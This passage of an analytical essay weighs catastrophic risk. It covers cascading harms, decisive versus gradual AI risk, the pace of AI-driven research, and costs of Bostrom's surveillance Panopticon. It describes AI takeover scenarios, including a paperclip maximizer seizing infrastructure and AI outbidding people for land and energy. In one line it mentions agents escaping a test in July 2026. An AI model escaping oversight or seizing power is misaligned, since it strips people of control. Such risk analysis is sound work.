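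The colours can't show moderate harms adding up because each describes a single ball. Bostrom's wider theory comes closer, since it allows for several inventions acting together and includes Type-2b vulnerabilities, which arise when many people each do slight damage. But he defines devastation as a "destructive event", and it is hard to call a run of unrelated epidemics, blackouts and market crashes one event. Whether such a run becomes a catastrophe depends on how the harms combine.

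### Adding, compounding and cascading

Harms add up when each does the same damage whatever else is happening. Deaths from smoking mostly work this way, since one smoker's lung cancer doesn't make another's more likely.

Harms compound when one makes the next worse or slows recovery. During the 1875 measles epidemic in Fiji, each case was more dangerous because so many people were ill at once. A hundred cases spread evenly over ten years would have killed far fewer people than a hundred cases in one week.

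Harms cascade when one failure causes another. On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio touched overgrown trees and shut down, and a software fault kept the operators from noticing. Other lines took on the extra load and shut down too, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. If each failure causes c further failures on average, and c is below 1, one initial failure leads to

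total failures = 1 / (1 − c)

The same arithmetic gave four measles cases for each imported one. The total is 2 when c is 0.5, 10 when c is 0.9, and 20 when c is 0.95, so a small loss of safety margin matters much more in a network that is already fragile. When c is 1 or more, the formula sets no limit on how far the failures spread.

### Decisive and accumulative risk from AI

The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) applies this kind of reasoning to artificial intelligence in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. Most writing on how AI could end civilization describes what she calls a decisive risk, a sudden large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The usual example is a superintelligent system told to make as many paperclips as possible, which takes over computers, factories and power grids to do so and becomes harder to stop with each gain. She contrasts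 this with an accumulative risk, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some further event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

Her example takes place in 2040. AI forgeries have polluted public information so badly that rational debate is nearly impossible. Criminals use networks of household devices to attack power grids. Governments watch their citizens more closely and have lost some of their trust. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

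Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that past civilizations collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that none of them was as interconnected as the modern world, where a local failure can spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. The second is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She accepts that the harms are complex, but thinks their complexity is a reason to monitor them. She also thinks the paperclip story is simple only because it leaves that complexity out.

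Her reply about interconnection explains how a shock spreads, but not why people couldn't recover from it. World output fell by about 3 per cent in 2020 and passed its earlier level the next year. In her theory, a modest disturbance could bring down a weakened society, but the attack in the 2040 example blacks out three continents. That would be a disaster for a healthy society too, so it is hard to tell how much the earlier decay contributed. A clearer example would be an ordinary shock, such as a bank failure, that a society could absorb before the harms built up but not after.

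### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower route to catastrophe that needs no single decisive event. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't run without human work. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it can't ignore all of them for long. In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century. If AI comes to do most of the work, people lose the influence that comes from being needed.

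Moderate harms could add up to a catastrophe without anyone planning it. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and a government may fear falling behind its rivals if it does the same. States that live on oil revenue tend to be less accountable to their citizens, and a state that lived on taxes from AI companies could become less accountable too. Remedies can also shift the problem. If the government taxes AI profits and pays everybody an income, people come to depend on the government just as it stops depending on them.

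In the milder version of this future, people are rich but have little say in what happens. In the worse version, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Like a stable tyranny, the milder version would meet neither of Bostrom's numerical tests. Each step towards it might look like a white ball, because it makes something cheaper or better.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts such a future as existential only if people lose meaningful influence and also permanently lose every realistic means of getting it back. Handing a great deal of work to machines isn't enough. So, as with collapses, the argument depends on whether people could reverse the process.

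*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes posted online, accepts that most people could lose their influence but doubts that everybody would. If AI systems earn no wages, the income goes to human owners of capital, and if they do, governments can tax them. The few dozen people who control the leading governments and AI companies would, with truthful AI advisers, see their own disempowerment coming and could agree to prevent it. The notes' guess is that everybody losing power to AI that does what its developers intend is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power in a few people, or a catastrophe caused by AI pursuing goals of its own. The notes also suggest that a slow process gives society time to understand it and respond.

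In the discussion that followed, defenders of the original argument answered that owning capital is only as safe as the state that enforces property rights. A worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, but somebody who lives on investments in an economy without jobs would have no other income if they lost them. The defenders also gave the example of the British tax office, which still collects money in the king's name although the king no longer decides how to spend it. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly and gradually, since Charles I fought his Parliament and was beheaded.

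The reply makes it seem less likely that everyone would lose power, but rule by a few dozen people would still be a disaster for the rest of humanity. Expecting people to respond in time also looks optimistic. Airlines improved after near misses only when the danger had been obvious, and people who are growing richer may not notice that they are losing control.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes a different objection to both theories. He says they include only feedback that makes matters worse and describe societies that slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas real people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares a new technology to an open door that people may decide not to walk through. The criticism isn't entirely fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people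 wouldn't resist. They expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, and governments to use AI to suppress protest before it becomes effective.

Jedlička also does not conclude that the future is safe. He thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could cause major social conflict before such AI exists, much as customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing can make it fail by rushing to withdraw their money. Resistance might stop one harm from building up but also be a serious shock itself.

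### A century of invention in a decade

When harms arrive slowly, there is time to repair the damage from one before the next. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that this time may shrink, because AI that can do researchers' work would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

They illustrate the effect by imagining that everything since 1925 had happened ten times as fast. The United States would have dropped the bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting the Manhattan Project. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that even a 24-hour deadline would have led to a much riskier choice.

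If everything sped up equally, history would take the same course in less time. But people can't think, learn or negotiate ten times as fast, and many institutions run on fixed schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this mismatch to going through the past century's technological changes while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. They estimate that the research effort available from AI grows at least 25-fold a year, because the computing power for running AI models grows 2.5-fold and the models become about ten times as efficient. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would grow far faster than it ever has. Allowing for good ideas becoming harder to find and for researchers duplicating each other's work, they calculate that total effort would have to grow about 600-fold to produce a century's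 progress in a decade. Even if AI's effort grew only fivefold a year, it would grow nearly ten-million-fold in that time.

The main objection is that research needs experiments as well as thought, and some experiments are slow. Researchers running a drug trial have to wait to see what happens to the patients. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that mathematics, computer science and simulation could advance quickly even if medicine didn't, that AI could design much better experiments, and that robots could eventually carry them out. To be cautious, they raise the requirement from 600-fold to 10,000-fold, which is still far below ten million.

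This assumes that enough extra thinking can make up for slow experiments, but thinking cannot shorten a step that takes a fixed time. The reply that some fields can make up for others works for average progress but is less reassuring about safety, because a danger and its remedy may come from different fields. For example, AI might find new ways to attack computers within hours, while a vaccine still needed months of trials.

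### How much AI speeds up research now

The evidence so far comes mostly from companies that sell AI. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, surveyed more than 600 scientists and analysed a sample of 15 million exchanges with Google's Gemini models. The scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research. Someone who works 45 hours a week could therefore do the same work in 38, a speed-up of about 18 per cent. The scientists also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a lot of AI output to check. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, writes that scientists use AI a lot but that it helps less in the laboratory.

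Anthropic has published a larger estimate. 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), a Chinese technology press article, reports that the company analysed over 200,000 conversations with its Claude models and surveyed 528 researchers. Anthropic estimated that AI could take over 27 to 52 per cent of the hours researchers spend on a new study if fully used, with a median of 38 per cent. Output would roughly double in statistics and computer science, and would rise 16-fold if AI automated the whole process.

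If AI takes over a share f of working hours and does that work instantly, output rises by a factor of 1 / (1 − f). A share of 38 per cent gives 1.6 times the output, and 52 per cent gives 2.1 times. Fitting a century's work into a decade takes tenfold output, which needs a share of 90 per cent. The 16-fold figure is high enough, but it is for full automation, which nobody has achieved. According to 新智元, Anthropic's own staff have reported a 12-fold gain in productivity with an unreleased model. This would be much stronger evidence if outsiders confirmed it, but it would still apply only to people who build AI, not to chemists or doctors.

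Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 scientists who use OpenAI's ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages about science. After about a third of their requests, scientists followed up to clarify, check or revise the answer. Of those who answered a survey, 98 per cent expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) points out that this is an expectation, not a measured speed-up. The survey also asked about a discovery that would take ten years without AI. About half thought AI would bring it forward by three to six years, according to Al Bayan's *580 ألف رسالة تكشف أسرار استخدام العلماء لـChatGPT.. والنتائج مفاجئة* (2026). That is a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.5 times.

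Al Bayan also reports criticisms from researchers outside the study. The scientists had chosen to join the programme, so they were probably keener on AI than most. An automated tool classified their messages, and no person checked the results. About 45 per cent of those surveyed said they had to spend time checking or correcting the answers. Some specialists worry that scientists who ask the same AI for ideas will converge on the same topics, which could mean more papers without more discoveries.

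Together, these studies suggest that AI now makes research between a fifth and two times faster, and more in some kinds of computer work. None of them measures how many discoveries scientists make. A forecast based on AI's recent growth could also be right even though today's gains are modest.

### Overlapping shocks

A simple model shows why the pace matters. Suppose that each harmful shock, such as an epidemic, a wave of cyberattacks or a financial crash, removes 5 per cent of society's capacity for five years, and that the damage then disappears. The average loss is

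average loss = shocks per year × loss per shock × years each shock lasts

If each shock lasts five years and causes a 5 per cent loss, one shock a decade produces an average loss of 0.1 × 5 × 5, or 2.5 per cent. One shock a year produces an average loss of 25 per cent, because five shocks are under way at any time on average.

The number under way also varies by chance. If shocks arrive independently at an average rate, this number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of independent random events. With an average of five, the probability of exactly n overlapping shocks is

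P(n) = 5ⁿ × e⁻⁵ / n!

The probabilities for n = 10 and above add up to about 3 per cent, which is the chance that at least half of society's capacity is out of action at any given moment. Such a spell would begin about once in 28 years and last about ten and a half months on average, since old shocks keep ending. That is far too short to meet Bostrom's economic test, though a year at half capacity could cause famine or war.

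If recovery also becomes ten times as fast, each shock lasts six months and the average loss returns to 2.5 per cent. If only half of the repair work speeds up tenfold and the rest doesn't speed up, each shock lasts 2.75 years.

| Shocks | Time to recover | Average number under way | Average loss | Chance of ten or more at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One a decade | 5 years | 0.5 | 2.5% | 1 in 6 billion |
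| One a year | 5 years | 5 | 25% | 3% |
| One a year | 2.75 years | 2.75 | 14% | 1 in 1,700 |
| One a year | 6 months | 0.5 | 2.5% | 1 in 6 billion |

Speeding up even half of the repair work makes an extreme pile-up about 55 times less likely but cuts the average loss by less than half. Present evidence suggests that society is much nearer the top row. If AI doubled both the pace of discovery and the number of shocks while recovery stayed the same, the average loss would be 5 per cent.

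This version only adds harms up. Suppose instead that they compound, because a damaged society has fewer people and resources for repairs. If it has lost a fraction L of its capacity, let each recovery take 5 / (1 − L) years. The loss settles where

L × (1 − L) = 0.25 × shocks per year

With one shock every two years, L is about 15 per cent, a little above the 12.5 per cent in the additive model. With nine shocks a decade, it is 34 per cent instead of 22.5. With one a year, it reaches 50 per cent. At higher rates the equation has no solution, because L × (1 − L) can never exceed 0.25, so repairs fall further behind and the society fails. The limit of one shock a year depends on the numbers chosen here, but any model in which damage slows repair this strongly will have a limit somewhere. Even at a lower rate of shocks, a run of bad luck can push a society past the point of recovery.

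Cascades make extreme losses more likely without changing the average loss. If the average number of shocks stays the same but they arrive in pairs, because one triggers another, the average loss is still 25 per cent. The chance of ten or more shocks at once, however, rises from 3 to 11 per cent.

Other changes to the model make its outcomes milder. If each shock removes 5 per cent of whatever capacity is left, ten shocks leave about 60 per cent, and the chance of losing half falls to about one in 1,400. Earlier shocks may also reduce the harm from later ones, as when a society that has been through several epidemics handles the next one better.

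### Can recovery keep up with discovery?

AI would speed up some repairs, since it could find and fix software faults, reroute supplies, and design drugs or replacement parts. But thinking is often already the quickest part of a repair. In January 2020, Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence. Trials took most of the rest of the year, and vaccinating the world took much longer. If AI had cut the design time to nothing, the vaccine would have arrived only a few days earlier.

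Institutions have similar limits. Courts have to hear both sides, legislatures sit on fixed timetables, and voters in most democracies choose a government only every few years. A treaty can't take effect until the last country whose agreement is required has agreed. Training a doctor takes about a decade, and a population that has lost many of its young adults needs about 20 years to raise more. Some of these delays are useful because they give people time to notice mistakes and object. A government that removed them to recover faster might also remove the checks that keep it answerable to its citizens, which is one of the harms Kulveit and colleagues fear.

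So it seems unlikely that recovery would become ten times as fast in every area. Discovery has slow steps too, but many dangerous discoveries, especially in software, don't depend on them. If AI did bring a century's progress in a decade, something like the third row of the table looks more plausible than the fourth, and compounding would make the outcome worse.

The weakest assumption is that ten times as much discovery brings ten times as many shocks. In the past, disasters haven't increased in proportion to technology. The wars in Clauset's data, for example, did not grow detectably larger as weapons improved. Better medicine has made epidemics less deadly even as travel has spread them faster. Discovery also produces vaccines, warning systems and stronger crops, and if these arrived ten times as fast, each shock might do less damage.

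Bostrom himself describes the cumulative effect of invention so far as "overwhelmingly positive". The world's population has grown about a thousandfold in ten thousand years, and incomes, living standards and life expectancy have risen over the past two centuries. The model leaves these gains out. A constant loss of 25 per cent would put an economy that grows by 2 per cent a year about 15 years behind where it would otherwise be, and faster discovery would probably raise growth. People who lived with a shock every year might therefore still be better off on average than we are.

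That argument doesn't apply to irreversible losses, or to a society whose repairs have fallen permanently behind, because later growth can't make up for either. The good record also comes from a time when people usually had decades to get used to an important invention before the next one arrived, so it is much weaker evidence about how they would cope at ten times that pace.

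## Does graded harm weaken the case for mass surveillance and global government?

Bostrom considers four ways to protect a vulnerable world and arrives at mass surveillance and global government by ruling out the other two. Stopping technological development everywhere would mean permanent stagnation, which he counts as an existential catastrophe. Changing people's motives would do little about lone attackers, as his estimate for halving the apocalyptic residual suggests. That leaves near-perfect preventive policing and strong global governance.

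Policing can deal with "easy nukes", where the danger comes from individuals, but not with a "safe first strike", where the attackers are states. Stronger control at home might make wars worse, since the bloodiest ones have depended on modern states' ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. A pathogen that could kill billions from a single release would require both mass surveillance and global government, because one state that refused to watch its citizens would endanger everybody. Bostrom compares such a state, even if it refused out of respect for personal freedom, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

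### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates intensive surveillance with the "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where one guard could watch every inmate. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, which AI software interprets. When the software detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them, which includes most buildings and vehicles. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. Bostrom says he chose the Orwellian name on purpose.

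He doesn't estimate the system's cost, but he points out that if the price fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Monitoring today's 8.2 billion people at that price would cost $1.15 trillion a year. He thinks the system would then probably save money, because it could nearly eliminate many kinds of crime and so reduce spending on police, courts and prisons.

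Bostrom says that protection against black balls is a considerable reason in favour of stronger policing and global governance, with a strength roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. But he doesn't recommend building either, and his paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance of these arguments". He accepts that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and make people afraid to be unusual, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative.

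His argument also supports only a narrow kind of power. The police would have to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns, and the global authority would have to settle only those disputes that could end in devastation. However, the hypothesis doesn't require that authority to be democratic. One superpower able to impose its will in an emergency would be enough.

### What a measure has to achieve to pay for itself

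If devastation were certain and nothing else could prevent it, almost any price would be worth paying. When both the harm and the probability come in degrees, people have to compare how much risk a measure removes with what it costs. Suppose that a measure costs a share c of world output every year, and that it reduces the yearly chance of a disaster by Δp. If the disaster would destroy L years' worth of output, the measure breaks even when

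Δp × L = c

A measure that costs 1 per cent of output each year breaks even against a disaster that would cost five years of output if it cuts the yearly chance of that disaster by 0.2 percentage points, or prevents one every 500 years. Against a disaster that would cost a tenth of a year's output, roughly what the world lost to COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021 compared with its earlier growth path, it has to cut the yearly chance by 10 points, or prevent one every ten years. Whether a surveillance tag worn around the neck is worth its cost could therefore depend on the size of the disaster it is meant to prevent.

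This leaves out the people who die. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, values a year of healthy life as much as raising 200 people's incomes by 1 per cent for a year, or about two years of one person's income. If a typical victim loses 40 years of life, each death is equivalent to losing 80 years of average income, and a disaster that kills 1 per cent of humanity is equivalent to losing 0.8 years of world output, on top of the economic damage.

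| Disaster | Output lost | Share of humanity that dies | Total loss, in years of output | Cut in yearly chance to break even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate | 0.1 years | 0.1% | 0.18 | 5.6 points |
| Severe | 1 year | 3% | 3.4 | 0.29 points |
| Devastating | 5 years | 15% | 17 | 0.06 points |

Counting lives makes surveillance easier to justify against disasters of every size, and most of all against the worst. Counting the smaller disasters also strengthens the case. Suppose a measure cuts the yearly chance of a moderate disaster by 1 percentage point, of a severe one by 0.1 and of a devastating one by 0.02. Its total benefit is worth 0.86 per cent of output a year, but a threshold that counts only devastation would include just 0.34 per cent. So grading the harm doesn't automatically favour the critics of surveillance.

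The loss of liberty counts heavily against mass surveillance. If living under constant observation were as bad for the average person as losing 5 per cent of their income, the total cost of the Panopticon would be 6 per cent of output instead of 1. To be worthwhile, it would then have to cut the yearly chance of devastation by about 0.35 percentage points, or prevent one such disaster every 280 years. Nobody has measured the loss of liberty, and it surely varies a great deal between people, but it is probably larger than the cost of the cameras.

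Bostrom is right that the reason for surveillance grows in proportion to the probability that the hypothesis is true, but the formula shows that it still may not be enough. Suppose that this probability is 10 per cent, that the black ball is equally likely to appear in any of the next 100 years, and that policing could stop half of the possible kinds. Surveillance then reduces the annual risk by 0.05 percentage points, a benefit worth 0.85 per cent of output, which is slightly less than the tags cost. If the probability is 50 per cent, the benefit is 4.25 per cent of output, enough to pay for the tags but not for a loss of liberty worth 5 per cent.

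A package of measures can be worth its cost even if part of it isn't. Suppose a disaster would cost five years of output. Screening laboratory staff costs 0.01 per cent of output and cuts the chance of the disaster by 0.2 percentage points. Putting tags on everybody costs another 1 per cent and cuts the chance by a further 0.1 points. Together the measures cost 1.01 per cent of output and bring benefits worth 1.5 per cent. But the tags alone cost 1 per cent and bring benefits worth only 0.5 per cent, so people would do better to stop after the screening. Bostrom answers that screening would do nothing against easy nukes, because everybody has the ingredients. In that scenario, the tags would provide nearly all the protection.

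### How good the policing has to be

The graded view also changes what counts as successful policing. If each of the 8,200 attackers mentioned earlier has a bomb that kills 160,000 people, every interception saves lives. But if they have pathogens that kill billions, missing one attacker is enough to cause that harm, so policing is of little use until it is nearly perfect.

| Share of attacks the police stop | Deaths from city bombs | Chance that somebody releases the pathogen |
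| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.3 billion | Nearly 100% |
| 90% | 131 million | Nearly 100% |
| 99% | 13 million | Nearly 100% |
| 99.99% | 131,000 | 56% |
| 99.999% | 13,000 | 8% |

A system that stopped 90 per cent of the bombs would be a great success, although 131 million people would still die. The same system would be worthless against the pathogen. This is why Bostrom asks for "extremely high reliability", and why the objection that harm comes in degrees is weakest against weapons that need only one user.

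The Panopticon might not be that reliable. If the software raised one false alarm per person per year, officers would have to check about 22 million alarms a day. At five minutes each, that would take only about 234,000 officers working eight-hour shifts. But there would be a million false alarms for every real attacker, so an officer who checked 96 alarms a day would find a real attacker about once in 45 years, and few people stay alert for something they may never see.

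A large pool of attackers makes the problem especially hard. If only a million trained people could release the pathogen and, on average, one of them wanted to, stopping 90 per cent of attempts would reduce the chance of a release from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent.

### Can heavy tails restore the case for precaution?

Some economists would say that break-even calculations like these fail for the disasters that matter most. Martin Weitzman made the best-known version of this argument in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), with a result he called the dismal theorem.

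An extra dollar is worth more to a poorer person. On a common assumption in economics, a person whose income falls to a tenth values an extra dollar 100 times as much as before, and one whose income falls to a hundredth values it 10,000 times as much. Suppose that a disaster becomes only eight times less likely each time the number of tenfold falls in income it causes doubles. We can compare disasters by multiplying how likely each one is by how much an extra dollar would be worth in it. If a disaster with one tenfold fall scores 100, one with two scores 1,250 and one with four scores about 1.6 million. The scores keep growing, so their sum has no limit. Taken literally, this means people should give up almost everything they have today to be slightly safer in the worst future.

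If the chances followed a bell curve, they would shrink fast enough to keep the sum finite. Weitzman argued that nobody can rely on that, because people have only limited data for estimating how widely outcomes vary, and uncertainty about the spread turns a bell curve into a curve with a heavy tail. He didn't expect anyone to pay an infinite price. Setting a limit on how bad things can get makes the answer finite, but the answer then depends heavily on that limit, which nobody knows.

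The climate economist William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). He agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters a great deal, but argued that the theorem holds only if the distribution has a sufficiently heavy tail and people regard falling consumption as unboundedly bad. If people did regard it that way, they would also pay almost anything to remove the tiniest chance of extinction from, say, an asteroid, which they don't do. He added that a climate catastrophe would require governments to keep doing nothing while the evidence accumulated.

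Nordhaus seems right about the infinite price. His point about correcting course is less reassuring for black balls, since Bostrom doubts that people would have time to respond once the danger became clear. A finite version of Weitzman's worry also still holds. Suppose that one disaster a year kills at least 1,000 people, and that death tolls follow the capped power laws described earlier. With a tail exponent of 0.5, disasters that kill more than 800 million people account for about 1.9 million expected deaths a year, and eliminating them would be worth 1.9 per cent of world output. Eliminating them would be worth 0.13 per cent of world output with an exponent of 0.7, and about $12 million a year worldwide with an exponent of 1.4.

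Estimates for past epidemics range from below 0.5 to about 0.9, so we can't tell from the data whether a measure that costs 1 per cent of output is worthwhile. Heavy tails can make the case for precaution strong, but they also make it very uncertain how strong it is. Nor do they show that surveillance is the right precaution, because the severity of the worst disasters is no reason to adopt a measure that does nothing about them.

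### Weighing a year of science

Clancy, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), applied this kind of comparison to a different precaution. He asked whether the world would be better off if it paused science for a year. A pause would delay both the benefits of research and what he calls the "time of perils", when small groups become able to engineer deadly pandemics.

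A simplified version of the model has a parent who cares about a child and a grandchild. If the pause doesn't happen, both generations face an extra yearly risk d of dying in an engineered pandemic, for one year longer. If each life is worth U, the cost is 2dU. The benefit goes to the grandchild, because research takes so long to reach most people. A year of science makes the grandchild's life about 0.125 per cent better through higher income and 0.261 per cent better through longer life. The two sides are equal when

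2d = 0.125% + 0.261%

so d is about 0.2 per cent a year. If the extra risk is lower than that, the parent should want science to continue.

The full model has more realistic timing. Clancy estimates that a discovery takes 20 years to become a technology and another 54 to reach the average person in the world, while an engineered virus would spread in weeks or months. He also assumes a 2 per cent chance each year that the world changes so much that past trends become useless for prediction. The break-even risk is then between 0.13 and 0.15 per cent a year. A risk at the top of that range is equivalent to a catastrophe that kills half of humanity every 320 years, or one that kills 1 per cent every six and a half years. The model has no threshold above which a pandemic counts as a different kind of event.

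For the actual risk he used a forecasting tournament on threats to human survival. It included 89 "superforecasters", people with a strong record in short-term prediction, and 14 specialists in biosecurity. He converted their answers into yearly risks:

| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity specialists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra yearly risk of dying in an engineered pandemic | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
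| Good done by $1 spent on science, in dollars given to someone who earns $50,000 | $326 | $239 |
| The same, with a more cautious model of health | $68 | $48 |
| Extra yearly risk of extinction | 0.00016% | 0.02286% |

Without any time of perils, a dollar spent on science would return $331, or $69 in the cautious model. Even the specialists' forecast therefore leaves most of the value of science intact if extinction is left out. The specialists' figure is like another COVID-19 pandemic every two and a half years, and the superforecasters' is like one every 48 years.

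The risk of extinction can change the answer, depending on how much the long-term future is worth. Clancy measures that value in years of the present world's total welfare. A pause is better if the future is worth more than about 95 to 470 such years on the specialists' forecast, or about 19,000 to 91,000 on the superforecasters'. Anyone who counts all of the 10¹⁶ future lives in Bostrom's estimate would favour a pause on either forecast, because 91,000 years of today's population comes to only about 10¹³ lifetimes. But discounting future welfare by a little over 0.05 per cent a year would reverse this on the superforecasters' figures, which Clancy leans towards.

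These forecasts have weaknesses. Few specialists took part, the two groups' estimates of extinction risk differ by a factor of about 140, and both groups answered in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Clancy thinks advances in AI are probably lowering the barriers to making biological weapons.

His figures also put an upper limit on the benefit of surveillance against engineered pandemics. If the Panopticon stopped all of them, the lives saved would be worth about 3.1 per cent of world output a year on the specialists' forecast and 0.17 per cent on the superforecasters', with each death again valued at 80 years of income. On the superforecasters' forecast, preventing these deaths would not by itself cover the cost of the tags. On the specialists' forecast it would, leaving about 2 per cent of output to weigh against the loss of liberty. Valuing future generations would raise both figures.

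Slowing science could also prolong the danger. According to Clancy's reading of the tournament, the specialists expect the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1 per cent of people to rise from 0.18 per cent before 2030 to 0.41 per cent by mid-century, and then to fall to 0.13 per cent. If science brings that fall, for example through better vaccines, faster science would shorten the dangerous period. In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Tabarrok makes the same point about the urn. If every dangerous invention has an antidote in the urn, drawing twice as fast halves the wait between the two. This argument holds only if antidotes speed up as much as weapons do, and slow steps such as vaccine trials may not speed up that much.

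### Tyranny as a harm that comes in degrees

The only drawbacks in the calculations so far are the expense and a constant loss of liberty. The power to prevent any serious crime could also fall into the wrong hands. Tabarrok calls a global surveillance state an existential risk in itself. It would have to stay in power for centuries to guard against dangerous inventions. He expects at least 15 per cent of the population to resent it strongly, and thinks crushing them could be a catastrophe by Bostrom's own standard. Such a state would also have a reason to hold back growth, because new industries create new groups that want political influence, as merchants and industrialists did in feudal Europe.

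He thinks a global government might even make black balls more likely. It would keep nuclear weapons to prevent regions from breaking away, use AI to watch everybody, and look for other technologies that strengthened its control. He is especially worried about an AI system that receives nearly everything people see and hear and can send armed police. The escape of OpenAI's agents from a test in July 2026 makes that worry easier to take seriously.

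Tabarrok also doubts that a world government would use its power well. Bostrom writes that effective global governance would make the problem of first strikes "trivial", because the authority could prohibit them. But existing governments can already tax pollution within their borders, and many subsidize fossil fuels instead. If a government with the power to prevent a disaster used it only half the time, the benefit in the break-even formula would be halved.

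Some of this goes too far. Governments rule many people who resent them without massacring them, and a world state with no foreign rivals would have less reason than today's states to develop new weapons. It might also prevent some of the killings Tabarrok lists, those that arose from wars between states, though he stresses that governments committed many of the deadliest within their own borders. He also has a strong reply to anyone who grades only the harms that surveillance prevents, which is that oppression comes in degrees too, and how long it lasts may matter most.

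Suppose that a tyranny is as bad for the average person as losing 30 per cent of their income, leaving aside the people it kills. Suppose also that the Panopticon cuts the yearly chance of devastation by 0.1 points, which is worth 1.7 per cent of output, and costs 1 per cent. The remaining 0.7 per cent is what it can afford to risk:

| How long the tyranny lasts | Loss, in years of output | Yearly chance of tyranny that cancels the gain |
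| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years | 3 | 1 in 430 |
| 70 years, about as long as the Soviet Union | 21 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 500 years | 150 | 1 in 21,000 |
| 1,000 years | 300 | 1 in 43,000 |

It would be hard to promise that a worldwide system of control would have less than a 1 in 21,000 chance each year of becoming a tyranny that lasted for centuries. In a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that past totalitarian states weakened partly because new leaders lost their predecessors' zeal, and partly because people could see that freer countries were doing better. A world government would leave no freer countries for comparison. Caplan guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. Spread evenly, that is about 1 in 20,000 a year,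 more than twice the break-even figure in the last row. This is only a guess, and it concerns the future in general, not a world that had built a Panopticon.

A permanent tyranny could also count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, since it might destroy humanity's potential forever. By Weitzman's reasoning, someone should make almost any sacrifice to avoid a small chance of unlimited loss. That would justify almost any sacrifice to build the Panopticon and almost any sacrifice to avoid it, so the reasoning doesn't settle whether to build it.

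Bostrom accepts that building such a system would risk what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", even if nobody intended that outcome. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez's warning that cameras in every home would be hard to dismantle, even if the police used them for years only with a warrant. But Bostrom replies that a careful project in calm times might prevent a worse one that frightened governments would launch in a crisis, and that surveillance might arrive anyway because it is convenient and keeps getting cheaper. The table should therefore include only the extra chance of tyranny that a project adds, which is smaller than the total chance and could be negative. It should also leave out the benefits of surveillance that would have come anyway.

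### Surveillance with guarantees

Bostrom suggests building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He also suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before it can operate, and showing each official only the information needed for a decision.

Nielsen develops a similar idea under the name "provably beneficial surveillance". He finds Bostrom's solution extreme and suspects there are others, but he thinks it is worth asking whether surveillance could suppress catastrophic risks while leaving people at least as free as they are now. By "provable" he means very strong guarantees, with proofs where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere. He thinks a mathematical proof about the whole system is impossible in the real world.

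He takes some encouragement from existing surveillance. Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about the average citizen, yet Apple, Google, Microsoft and the US National Security Agency seem to have done relatively little harm to individuals. He doesn't offer them as models, and he admits that Apple has no power of life and death over him, but he thinks it would help to understand why they have done less damage. He also notes that most surveillance agencies have had little outside oversight and no effective competition, and have rarely shared the work among organizations with different motives. Since designers have hardly tried these safeguards, he expects easy improvements.

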